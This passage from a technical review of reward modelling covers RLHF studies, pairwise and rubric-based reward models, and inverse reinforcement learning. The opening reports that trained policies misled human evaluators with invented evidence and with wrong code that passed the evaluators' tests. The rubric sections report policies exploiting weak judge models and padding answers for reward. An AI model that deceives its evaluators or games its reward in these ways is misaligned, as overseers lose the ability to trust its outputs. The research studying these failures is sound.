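The models' actual correctness barely changed. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become careless. After training, the first model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The second wrote wrong programs that were harder to read but passed all the tests the evaluators thought of. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, it improved, and the models' wrong responses misled evaluators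 far less often.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* presented the misleading behaviour as an unintended result of standard training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025). In the question task, neither reward model received the passage, so neither had the information needed to identify the right answer. The policy received only a short extract, which in 86 to 88 per cent of cases didn't contain enough information to answer. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

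Chandna and colleagues repeated the question task with the general reward model. With the same setup, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original study. They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer policy model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they kept the newer model but shortened the texts again, it learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose.

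Wen and colleagues replied that the information was missing by design, because real evaluators can't check long texts in limited time either. This fairly describes many annotation jobs, but their own evaluators had the passage, and they didn't report in the paper that the reward models lacked it. The critics didn't repeat the human study, the programming task or the run with the task-specific reward model, so the human results still show that a policy trained on a reward that can't detect errors may become better at getting errors past people. But these results are poor evidence of how often this happens when the reward model and the policy have the information they need.

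### Reward models that compare two responses and explain the choice

An ordinary preference model scores each response separately, in a single pass. A *pairwise generative reward model* takes two responses together, writes out its reasoning and then picks the better one. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Alibaba for creative writing, mostly in Chinese. For each pair, the model writes principles suited to the request, then a critique of both texts, then a score from 0 to 10 for each text.

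Training the reward model requires no reference text, because the annotator's choice serves as the known answer. The researchers selected about 10,000 pairs from their writing-preference data and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write sample critiques. They presented each pair in both orders, since Claude gave the first text the higher score about 60 per cent of the time. They kept only the pairs where Claude agreed with the annotator both times, and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the critiques. They then trained the model with GRPO, using a reward of 1 if it scored the preferred text higher and −1 if it scored it lower, with smaller rewards when the two scores were close.

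Training a writing model requires converting the comparisons into rewards for single responses. Comparing every pair in a group of 16 would take 120 comparisons per prompt. The *Writing-Zero* method instead picks one of the policy's responses at random as a temporary reference and compares the others with it. A response gets an advantage of 1 if it beats the reference and −1 if it doesn't.

Suppose the policy writes four letters, and the judge would consistently rank them A, B, C, D from best to worst. If C is the reference, A and B get 1 and D gets −1. If B is the reference, only A gets 1. Averaged over the possible references, leaving out comparisons of a letter with itself, A gets 1, B gets ⅓, C gets −⅓ and D gets −1. The expected reward depends on a response's rank in its group, so it requires no zero point and no common scale across prompts. A single randomly chosen reference gives a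 much cruder reward. If A is the reference, B, C and D all get −1, although B is a good letter. The researchers discard prompts with such lopsided results, defined for a group of 16 as at least 13 responses receiving the same reward.

They compared this method with GRPO on an ordinary preference model's scores. They started once from a Qwen3 model without fine-tuning and once from their own fine-tuned writing model. WritingBench is a public benchmark. The in-house score comes from a separate reward model trained on preferences for the test requests:

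| Starting model | Training reward | WritingBench | In-house score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B-Base | None | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-32B-Base | Single scores | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Qwen3-32B-Base | Comparisons (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned writer | None | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Fine-tuned writer | Single scores | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Fine-tuned writer | Comparisons (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The two tests favour different rewards. For the untuned model, the in-house score is more credible, because Jia and colleagues found that after training on single scores, some responses became unreadable but still scored highly on WritingBench. The responses from this training were also about 45 per cent longer than Writing-Zero's and contained seven times as much text praising or justifying themselves.

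Human readers also compared the fine-tuned models on 166 requests. They preferred Writing-R1 to the model it started from in 47 cases and the starting model in 13, with the rest tied. Against the model trained on single scores, Writing-R1 won 28 cases and lost 18, with 120 ties, a difference that could easily be chance. Its advantage was therefore clear only over the starting model, which had no reinforcement learning. The researchers report no human comparison for the untuned model, where the two rewards differed most.

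The comparing model was less accurate than the ordinary model. On two sets of human preferences about writing, it agreed with the annotators 57.5 and 54.8 per cent of the time, compared with 64.7 and 62.8 per cent for the ordinary model and 50 per cent for guessing. The comparing model had trained on much less data, and the researchers stopped its training early because they were discarding over 95 per cent of the prompts as too easy or too hard. Averaging its judgements over eight attempts raised its agreement to 59.2 and 57.6 per cent.

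As Huang and colleagues found with answer checkers, a less accurate judge can be the safer training reward if its mistakes are harder to exploit. How the rewards are used in training may also matter. Under GRPO, a single response with an extreme score in a group of 16 can get an advantage of almost 3.9, while a win over the reference is never worth more than 1. *Writing-Zero* changed both the reward model and the algorithm, so its results don't show how much each change contributed.

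## Rubrics scored by a judge model

A rubric puts the grading criteria in writing, whereas a preference model's score doesn't show what the annotators valued. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes analytic rubrics, which grade several aspects of a response separately, from atomic rubrics, which consist of yes-or-no statements. Most of the rewards below start from yes-or-no statements.

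### From criteria to a reward

Suppose someone writes that their father has had crushing chest pain for twenty minutes and asks what to do. A rubric for this prompt might have four weighted criteria, one of them negative. The last two columns show how a judge marks a short response and a long one:

| Criterion | Weight | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call an ambulance now | 5 | yes | yes |
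| Recommends chewing an aspirin unless he is allergic | 3 | no | yes |
| Says not to drive him to hospital | 2 | no | yes |
| Suggests waiting to see whether the pain passes | −4 | no | yes |

Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the judge decides that it holds and 0 otherwise. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the reward

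$$R=\frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0}w_k\,g_k+\sum_{k:\,w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}.$$

A response earns the weight of each good feature it has and each bad feature it avoids. The short response gets (5 + 4)/14, or 0.64. The long one gets (5 + 3 + 2)/14, or 0.71, although it contradicts itself on the most dangerous point. In a weighted sum, two useful details can outweigh a serious mistake.

HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, instead subtracts the negative points and divides by the sum of the positive weights alone. The two responses then get 0.5 and 0.6. For a given prompt, the two scoring methods are linear functions of each other, so both give the same GRPO advantages.

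### Training on rubric scores

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) built one dataset in medicine and one in science, each with about 20,000 prompts. They gave a strong language model each question with its reference answer and had it write a rubric. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, each labelled by the model as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

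The paper tests two ways of combining the criteria. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion separately, and a program computes a weighted sum, using 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 for the four labels. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response a single rating from 1 to 10. Another version uses the same few general criteria for every prompt. For comparison, the paper also trains policies on ratings that the judge gives without a rubric, both when it sees the reference answer and when it doesn't.

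Implicit aggregation did best. Compared with ratings from a judge that saw neither a rubric nor a reference answer, it produced relative gains of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. It did only slightly better than ratings against a reference answer. The general criteria did worse, and Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to the criteria missing what each prompt specifically requires.

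GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the HealthBench responses, so some of the HealthBench gain may reflect the policy adapting to this judge. The GPQA gain is smaller but more convincing, because GPQA answers are option letters, which can be checked without a judge.

Negative criteria can easily end up with the wrong sign. Gunjal and colleagues define a pitfall as a criterion describing a mistake that a good response avoids, so meeting this criterion adds to the reward. But the pitfall in their published medical example says that the response does not mention the risks of correcting a patient's blood acidity too quickly. Because its weight is positive (0.9), explicit aggregation would reward leaving out the risks. In a separate test, removing all pitfalls left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2 per cent. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that language models are poor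 at anticipating which mistakes matter, though inconsistent wording may also have contributed.

### Experts, reference answers and preferences

Gunjal and colleagues also compared rubrics from different sources, training on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing on 1,000 others:

| Training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Ratings without a reference | 23.9 |
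| Ratings against a reference | 31.7 |
| Rubrics by a model without a reference | 32.0 |
| Rubrics by physicians | 34.8 |
| Rubrics by a model with a reference | 35.9 |

When a model was shown a reference answer, it wrote rubrics that were about as useful for training as those written by physicians. The rubrics it wrote without the reference were barely better than having a judge rate responses against a reference answer. Expert knowledge therefore seems to matter more than who turns it into criteria. An expert may only need to write or approve one good answer, which is usually less work than listing everything a judge should check.

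Many open-ended tasks lack even that answer, but have a record of which responses people preferred. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses such preferences to train a rubric writer and a judge, both 8-billion-parameter models. The rubric writer reads the prompt and writes a rubric. The judge reads the prompt, the rubric and two responses, and predicts which response the annotator chose. Both models receive a reward of 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the judge receives an extra reward if it addresses every criterion in the required format. Because the rubric writer never sees the responses, it can't reveal the right choice in the rubric.

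After supervised fine-tuning on synthetic examples, the two models are trained in alternation, with each round updating the judge while the writer is fixed, then the writer while the judge is fixed. The judge goes first because the writer's reward is mostly noise if the judge can't yet apply a good rubric. On ten tests of agreement with preferences or instructions, the trained pair averaged 74.8 per cent, compared with 70.1 for an earlier pair trained only by supervised fine-tuning and 58.9 for the same base model with prompting alone. Training the writer first lowered the average to 72.4. About 1.8 points of that 2.4-point drop came from one test of precise instruction-following, so the evidence that the order matters in general is weak.

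They also used the pair as a reward for training a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. The policy's average score on instruction-following and preference benchmarks rose from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 when they used RM-R1, a reward model that reasons without a separate rubric writer. But the learned rubrics may reflect the annotators' biases. If annotators tend to choose longer answers, a criterion that rewards detail helps the judge predict their choices, whether or not the detail is useful.

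### Criteria for a particular pair

A rubric written from the prompt alone may not cover the difference that matters between two good responses. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, extend their work on Writing-Zero by having a judge list the differences between two responses, then write weighted criteria for that pair. A fixed set of written principles, the *meta-rubric*, guides how the judge chooses the criteria. For each criterion, the judge gives a score $v_k$ from −2 to 2, depending on which response is better and by how much. A program then computes

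$$s=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,v_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Suppose a judge compares two condolence letters, one that recalls a fishing trip and one that offers help with the funeral. Relative to the second letter, the first scores 2 on personal memories, which has weight 3, and −1 on practical help, which has weight 2. The first letter wins with a weighted average of (3 × 2 − 2 × 1)/5, or 0.8. In training, the judge compares each response with another chosen at random from its group, as in Writing-Zero. Programs check requirements such as word limits, and the trainer adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each one.

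Jia and colleagues have another model propose edits to the meta-rubric, and they keep those that make the judge agree more often with about 2,000 human choices. The judge itself isn't trained. On RewardBench v2, a test of preference judgments, the full system was right 90.7 per cent of the time. It scored 88.9 per cent without the step that lists the differences, 86.2 when it wrote the criteria from the prompt alone, and 86.1 when it scored each response separately.

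When Jia and colleagues trained a policy, its average score over five benchmarks was 71.3, compared with 69.4 for separate rubric scores and 68.4 for an ordinary scalar reward model. JudgeMark-v2 accounts for nearly three quarters of the gain over the scalar model, and the score on EQ-Bench fell by a point. A judge that chooses its criteria after reading both responses could choose ones that favour the response it already prefers. Judging the responses in both orders, as they do on the preference tests, removes the effect of position but doesn't prevent this.

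### When the policy exploits the judge

Zeng and colleagues suggested that rewards from an AI model's judgment would avoid the over-optimisation seen with learned reward models. Mahmoud and colleagues tested rubric rewards for over-optimisation by training against one judge and evaluating with three others. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they trained once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the responses with the same rubrics, and a response received credit for a criterion only if all three agreed.

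The training judge and the panel mark the same responses against the same rubrics, so any difference between their scores comes from the marking. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the training reward kept rising, but the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36. The policy's score on HealthBench, graded by a fifth model, also rose from 21.4 to 29.3 per cent by step 200 and then fell to 27.7 by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the HealthBench score reached 31.6 per cent with no comparable decline. Over-optimisation can therefore still occur when a general-purpose model is the judge, although a better judge can greatly reduce it.

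Mahmoud and colleagues also measured an *exploitation rate*. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit and calculated the weighted share that all three panel models rejected. If a policy newly earns credit for ten equally weighted criteria and all three models reject four of them, the rate is 40 per cent.

| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate |
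|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Part of the rise may come from how the rate is defined. Once the policy stops improving, few of its new credits are real, so the judge's ordinary mistakes make up a larger share of them. The gap between the two rewards is therefore stronger evidence of exploitation than the rise in the rate. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in the medical runs, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

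The lower rates for GPT-OSS-120B are harder to interpret, because some of its disagreements with the panel may be the panel's mistakes. On a separate set of responses marked by human experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, while GPT-4o-mini did worse.

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to describe 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and sort them into three types of error. In 36.0 per cent, the judge gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion. In the chest-pain example, it would accept advice to take aspirin even if the advice didn't mention allergies. In another 34.6 per cent, the judge credited something the response only implied, such as treating a remark that every minute counts as an instruction to call an ambulance. The remaining 29.4 per cent were loose matches, such as accepting "see a doctor" when the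 criterion required "call an ambulance". GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three types were almost the same.

### What the rubric leaves out

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse response if the rubric omits something important. To distinguish this problem from marking errors, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the original policy with the one trained on medical prompts with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, first with the rubric and then without it. Both comparisons produced a majority winner for 432 of the 500 prompts. Of these, the panel preferred the trained policy on 373 with the rubric, but preferred the original on 355 without it.

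When judging without the rubric, the panel also rated each response from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

These ratings also depended on criteria, however, because the panel had instructions to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. A judge with different instructions might have given length less weight. No people made the comparison, so the result shows that the two standards conflict but not which one users would choose.

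The conflict is consistent with how rubric writers distribute weight. In the rubrics used for training, *presence-based* criteria, which reward a response for containing something such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight. *Absence-based* criteria, which concern errors or unwanted content, carried 8.6 per cent. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that responses met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of absence-based criteria they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

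Suppose a rubric has ten criteria that check whether the response includes particular content and one that requires it to contain no false statements, all with equal weight. A policy adds five claims to an otherwise accurate response, which satisfies two more criteria. If each claim independently has a 10 per cent chance of being false, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one is. The two extra criteria raise the score by 2/11, or 0.18, while the risk of a false statement lowers it by 0.04 on average, so the longer response scores higher on average. Once the response contains one false statement, adding more does not lower the score further. Padding does not lower it either if no criterion covers relevance or length.

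Rubric writers can list what an answer should contain more easily than every way it could go wrong. A physician can name the four facts that a response about chest pain needs, but not every false claim that a policy might add. A general criterion against errors removes the need to list them, but the judge then has to check every claim in the response, which is much harder than checking whether it states a given fact.

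The correlations across training checkpoints are consistent with this explanation. As responses to a prompt met more presence-based criteria, they tended to contain more claims, including more false ones, but the share that were false hardly changed. Errors therefore increased mainly because the responses contained more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that they didn't change the rubric weights experimentally, so the correlations don't establish that the imbalance caused the decline.

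### Remedies

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to decide when to stop training without using another judge. They include the rubric in the policy's prompt, have the policy write responses, and measure how much less probable those responses become when they remove the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write such responses without seeing the rubric. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. However, this method only measures how well the policy has learned to follow the rubric, so it can't detect a rubric that rewards the wrong things.

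*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of decisions left to the judge. The tasks combine images and text, and many criteria concern a value that a program can check, such as a time or a number. A language model extracts the value from the response. It isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy it when the response doesn't state one. A program then compares the two values. The judge marks only the remaining criteria. It isn't given the image, because it might otherwise work out the answer itself and credit the response for it.

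They also separate essential criteria from additional ones. A response that fails any essential criterion gets a reward of zero, however many additional criteria it satisfies. If it were essential both to advise calling an ambulance and not to advise waiting, the long chest-pain response would drop from 0.71 to 0 and the short one would stay at 0.64. But on a hard prompt, every response may fail an essential criterion and get zero, which leaves GRPO no reward differences to learn from.

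On three training sets, this method averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 across 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 for checking only the final answer. Yu and colleagues report that hiding the answers and using programs also reduced exploitable false positives. But for each run they reported the checkpoint with the best benchmark average, so their results would not show a late decline caused by reward hacking. Their tasks also have many checkable parts, so the gains may not extend to tasks with few, such as writing a condolence letter.

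Other proposals change where the criteria come from or when they apply. Bansal, Amer and colleagues use feedback from subject-matter experts in rubric rewards for agents (*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, 2026). In Gunjal and colleagues' comparison, physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics a model wrote from reference answers, so expert authorship alone may not improve the result. Expert feedback could still help if experts add criteria for mistakes they see the policy make.

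Gunjal and colleagues also suggest a curriculum that rewards essential correctness first and gives more weight to style or safety later. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) applies curriculum learning to tasks without an exact check. A curriculum can keep a policy from earning easy points for style before its answers are right, but it doesn't add criteria that the rubric lacks.

A more direct remedy is to write new criteria during training, when the policy's mistakes become visible. OnlineRubrics, a 2025 method, does this by comparing pairs of responses. According to figures that Xu and colleagues collected, it raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark scored by a judge model, from 33.5 to 55.0 per cent. The win rate corrected for response length fell from 36.2 to 30.4 per cent. The figures come from separate papers, so the comparison is rough, but they suggest that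 updating the criteria doesn't stop a policy from gaining reward through length. Xu and colleagues' own learned rubrics raised the uncorrected win rate to 56.2 per cent and the corrected one to 44.8 per cent.

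## How inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from expert behaviour

Preferences and rubrics require someone to evaluate responses. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) needs only expert-written responses, and it looks for a reward that would explain why the expert wrote those and not others. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that the method suits language models because everything about the decision process is known except the reward.

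### Many rewards fit the same expert

Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000): given the behaviour of an optimal expert, find the reward that the expert is maximising. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and the expert chooses action $a_1$ in state $s$. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, derives the condition under which this choice is optimal. For every other action $a$,

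$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a_1)\,V(s')\;\ge\;\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),$$

where $V(s')$ is the expected reward from the next state onward if the expert continues to choose. If every state has the same reward, $V$ is the same everywhere and the two sides are equal. The expert's choice is then optimal, but so is any other. In the same way, a reward that gives every condolence letter a score of 0 makes the skilled writer's letter optimal, along with a blank page.

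Less trivial rewards also fit the expert's behaviour. The writer's letters might be the best available under a reward for personal memories, for correct spelling, or for both. Later methods differ mainly in how they choose among the rewards that fit.

### Matching averages

Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r=\sum_i w_i f_i$. For any given weights, a policy's expected reward then depends only on the average value of each feature under that policy. A learner whose averages match the expert's therefore earns as much as the expert, even if it never finds the true weights.

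Suppose 80 per cent of the writer's letters recall a memory, and the letters average 150 words. A policy that matches both averages does as well as the writer on any weighted sum of these two features. But it might write 180 words whenever it recalls a memory and 30 words otherwise, which the writer never does. It might also get the father's name wrong, because neither feature covers names. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, explain that methods that match feature averages generally fail to reproduce the expert's behaviour unless the features are carefully chosen so that some weighted sum of them explains that behaviour.

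### Maximum entropy

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the most random, or highest-entropy, policy among those that match the expert's averages. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) justifies this choice with a game in which an adversary may pick the true distribution from all those consistent with the data. The highest-entropy choice minimises the expected log loss in this game. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) describes the highest-entropy policy as the least biased explanation of the data.

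Ziebart and colleagues later refined the rule for settings where actions have random results. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the two versions are identical when each action has only one possible result, as in text generation.

The resulting policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\exp(r(x,y))$. This is the closed form for the best KL-penalised policy with $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference policy. The expert no longer has to choose the best response every time, only to choose better responses more often. This also rules out a constant reward in most cases. The best policy under a constant reward is the reference policy, so the reward must vary if the expert chooses differently from the reference.

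### The central gradient

With a general reference policy, IRL looks for the reward that maximises

$$L(r)=\mathbb{E}_{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\max_{\pi}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big),$$

where $\mathbb{E}_E$ is an average over the expert's responses. The first term is high if the reward scores the expert's responses highly. The second keeps the reward from scoring everything highly, because it subtracts what the best policy could earn.

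For a single prompt, substituting the closed form for the best policy $\pi_r$ turns the second term into $\beta\log Z(x)$, with $Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If the reward has parameters $\theta$, the derivative of that term is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\beta\log Z(x)=\sum_y\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\,\nabla_\theta r(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}\big[\nabla_\theta r(x,y)\big],$$

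and the whole gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L=\mathbb{E}_{E}\big[\nabla_\theta r(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}\big[\nabla_\theta r(x,y)\big].$$

Each update raises the reward of the expert's responses and lowers the reward of the policy's own, so nobody has to label the policy's responses as bad. If the policy writes a response as often as the expert does, the two changes cancel. Learning stops when no change in $\theta$ would help distinguish the policy's responses from the expert's. Because $\pi_r$ depends on $r$, the policy has to be retrained whenever the reward changes. Ho and Ermon say that many IRL methods need an extremely large amount of computation because of this inner loop of reinforcement learning.

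Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, the reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and the KL weight $\beta$ is 1. The expert chooses A 70 per cent of the time, B 20 per cent and C 10 per cent. All rewards start at zero, so the first policy is the reference policy. The gradient for each answer is the expert's share minus the policy's share:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
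| Expert's share | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Policy's share at the start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Reward after one update (step size 1) | 0.37 | −0.13 | −0.23 |
| Policy's share under that reward | 46.4% | 28.1% | 25.5% |
| Reward at the end, up to a constant | 0.74 | −0.51 | −1.20 |
| Policy's share at the end | 70% | 20% | 10% |

The closed form also gives each final reward, as the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's share to the reference policy's share. For A, this is log(0.7 ÷ 0.333), or 0.74. B's reward ends lower than it started, even though the expert sometimes chooses B, because the expert chooses it less often than the reference policy does.

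### Discriminators and Q-functions

Ho and Ermon proved that if the reward can be any function and there is no penalty on it, the policy trained on the inferred reward takes each action in each state exactly as often as the expert does. This is useless with a finite set of demonstrations, because the policy would never do anything missing from the data.

Their method, GAIL, instead trains a *discriminator*, a classifier that tries to tell the expert's behaviour from the policy's. *Imitation Learning* (2021), a survey, describes the loop. The trainer samples behaviour from the policy, updates the discriminator on it, then updates the policy to make the two harder to tell apart, and repeats. If $D(y)$ is the estimated probability that a response came from the expert, one possible reward is $\log D(y)$. The best discriminator is

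$$D(y)=\frac{\pi_E(y)}{\pi_E(y)+\pi(y)},$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's distribution. Against the uniform policy in the example, it gives 0.68 for A, 0.38 for B and 0.23 for C, so the policy learns to write A more often.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), another survey, explains that when training succeeds, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything. By then it scores A, B and C equally, so a trainer can't reuse it as a reward for another policy. In principle, the trainer can still recover the expert's preferences, since $\log\frac{D(y)}{1-D(y)}+\log\pi(y)=\log\pi_E(y)$. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed AIRL, an adversarial method meant to return a usable reward. They report that its rewards still work when the environment responds differently to the agent's actions. This matters for robots, but less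 for writing a letter, where adding a token always has the same effect.

Training two models against each other can be unstable. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoid the contest by learning one function, $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, including the reward for everything that follows and a bonus for randomness. With $V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, it determines both the policy and the reward:

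$$\pi(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)},\qquad r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big].$$

IQ-Learn therefore searches only for $Q$, instead of for both a reward and a policy. Garg and colleagues prove that the objective is concave in $Q$, so it has a single best solution, though it may not be concave in the parameters of a neural network that represents $Q$. Given one demonstration of a simulated humanoid walking, IQ-Learn scored 5,227, close to the expert's 5,313, while GAIL scored 233. In a simpler hopping task, the rewards IQ-Learn inferred had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones.

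### Why IRL can return the same policy as SFT

In the three-answer example, IRL ended with a policy that chooses A, B and C as often as the expert. SFT on enough of the expert's choices would have produced the same policy without any reward. To see why, take the expression for the reward behind implicit PRMs, $r=\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z$, and substitute it into the IRL objective. The terms with $Z$ cancel:

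$$L(r)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{E}\big[\log\pi_r(y\mid x)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{E}\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The last term doesn't depend on the reward, so IRL maximises the log-probability of the expert's responses, as SFT does. If the reward is unrestricted, any policy that can be made by reweighting the reference policy is optimal for some reward, so both methods search the same set of policies with the same objective. If both also find the best solution, they return the same policy.

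Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards, training a reward model on preferences and then a policy gives the same result as training the policy directly on those preferences.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove the equivalence token by token. Without discounting and without an extra penalty on the reward, SFT is a special case of IQ-Learn, and the SFT model's log-probability for a token is

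$$\log\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(a_t\mid s_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

a reward plus a potential-based shaping term. They conclude that an SFT model already contains a reward for every token.

The reward $\log\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is of little use on its own. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the best policy for it is the SFT model itself. Without the bonus, the policy would favour short responses, because each extra token adds a log-probability of at most zero. Li and colleagues instead use the difference between the final SFT model's log-probability and that of a copy saved halfway through SFT. This reward is positive for tokens that the second half of SFT made more probable, so reinforcement learning pushes the policy further in that direction on responses it generates itself. They report consistent improvements over SFT on instruction-following benchmarks. These gains are consistent with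 the equivalence, because the added training optimises a different objective from SFT.

### Training on the policy's own outputs

SFT trains the model to predict the next token of an expert's text, but when the model is used, it continues its own text. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of departing from anything the expert would write, a 300-token letter has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one departure. After a departure, the model is continuing text unlike the demonstrations it was trained on. Ho and Ermon call this compounding error. IRL compares whole responses, so it can lower the reward of letters that go wrong in this way.

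In robotics, training on the learner's own behaviour also teaches it to recover from mistakes. Swamy and colleagues point out that this benefit doesn't obviously carry over to a language model that can't delete a token. A model can partly recover if it can write "Wait, that's wrong" before its final answer, but not if every token it writes is part of that answer, as when it writes a letter directly.

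Inverse reinforcement learning may also help when the policy can't match the expert exactly. SFT heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to anything the expert wrote, so a small model may spread its probability over many styles and write some of them badly. Reinforcement learning penalises it for writing responses with low rewards, so it can keep to the styles it handles well. This requires a reward that is accurate on the policy's outputs, including bad ones unlike anything the expert wrote.

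Sampling by itself adds no information about what the expert values. Swamy and colleagues note that only the reward model scores the new samples, and it learned from the original data. In one of their experiments on summarising Reddit posts, they nearly tripled the number of prompts on which the policy generated its own training samples, but its win rate hardly rose.

### Restricting the reward

Datasets usually contain one expert response per prompt. An unrestricted reward could fit such data by scoring that response far above every other text, and the resulting policy would only copy it. A reward that depends on a few features can't single out one response, so it must be fitted to what the expert's responses have in common. This helps only if the features include what makes the responses good.

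Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, test a reward of this kind. Their method, PARED, describes each response by eight numbers: ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness from a 27-billion-parameter model, the response's length, and its mix of topics. A simple discriminator learns to separate expert responses from the policy's using these numbers, their squares and their products. The demonstrations are GPT-5.1's answers to the same kinds of prompts for adults and for children, and the policy is a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The figures below are win rates against the original Qwen model, according to a judge model and leaving out ties:

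| Training | 500 demonstrations | 4,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.9 | 79.0 |
| PARED | 64.6 | 72.1 |
| SFT, then PARED | 65.5 | 85.8 |
| RL on the two ratings alone | – | 72.4 |
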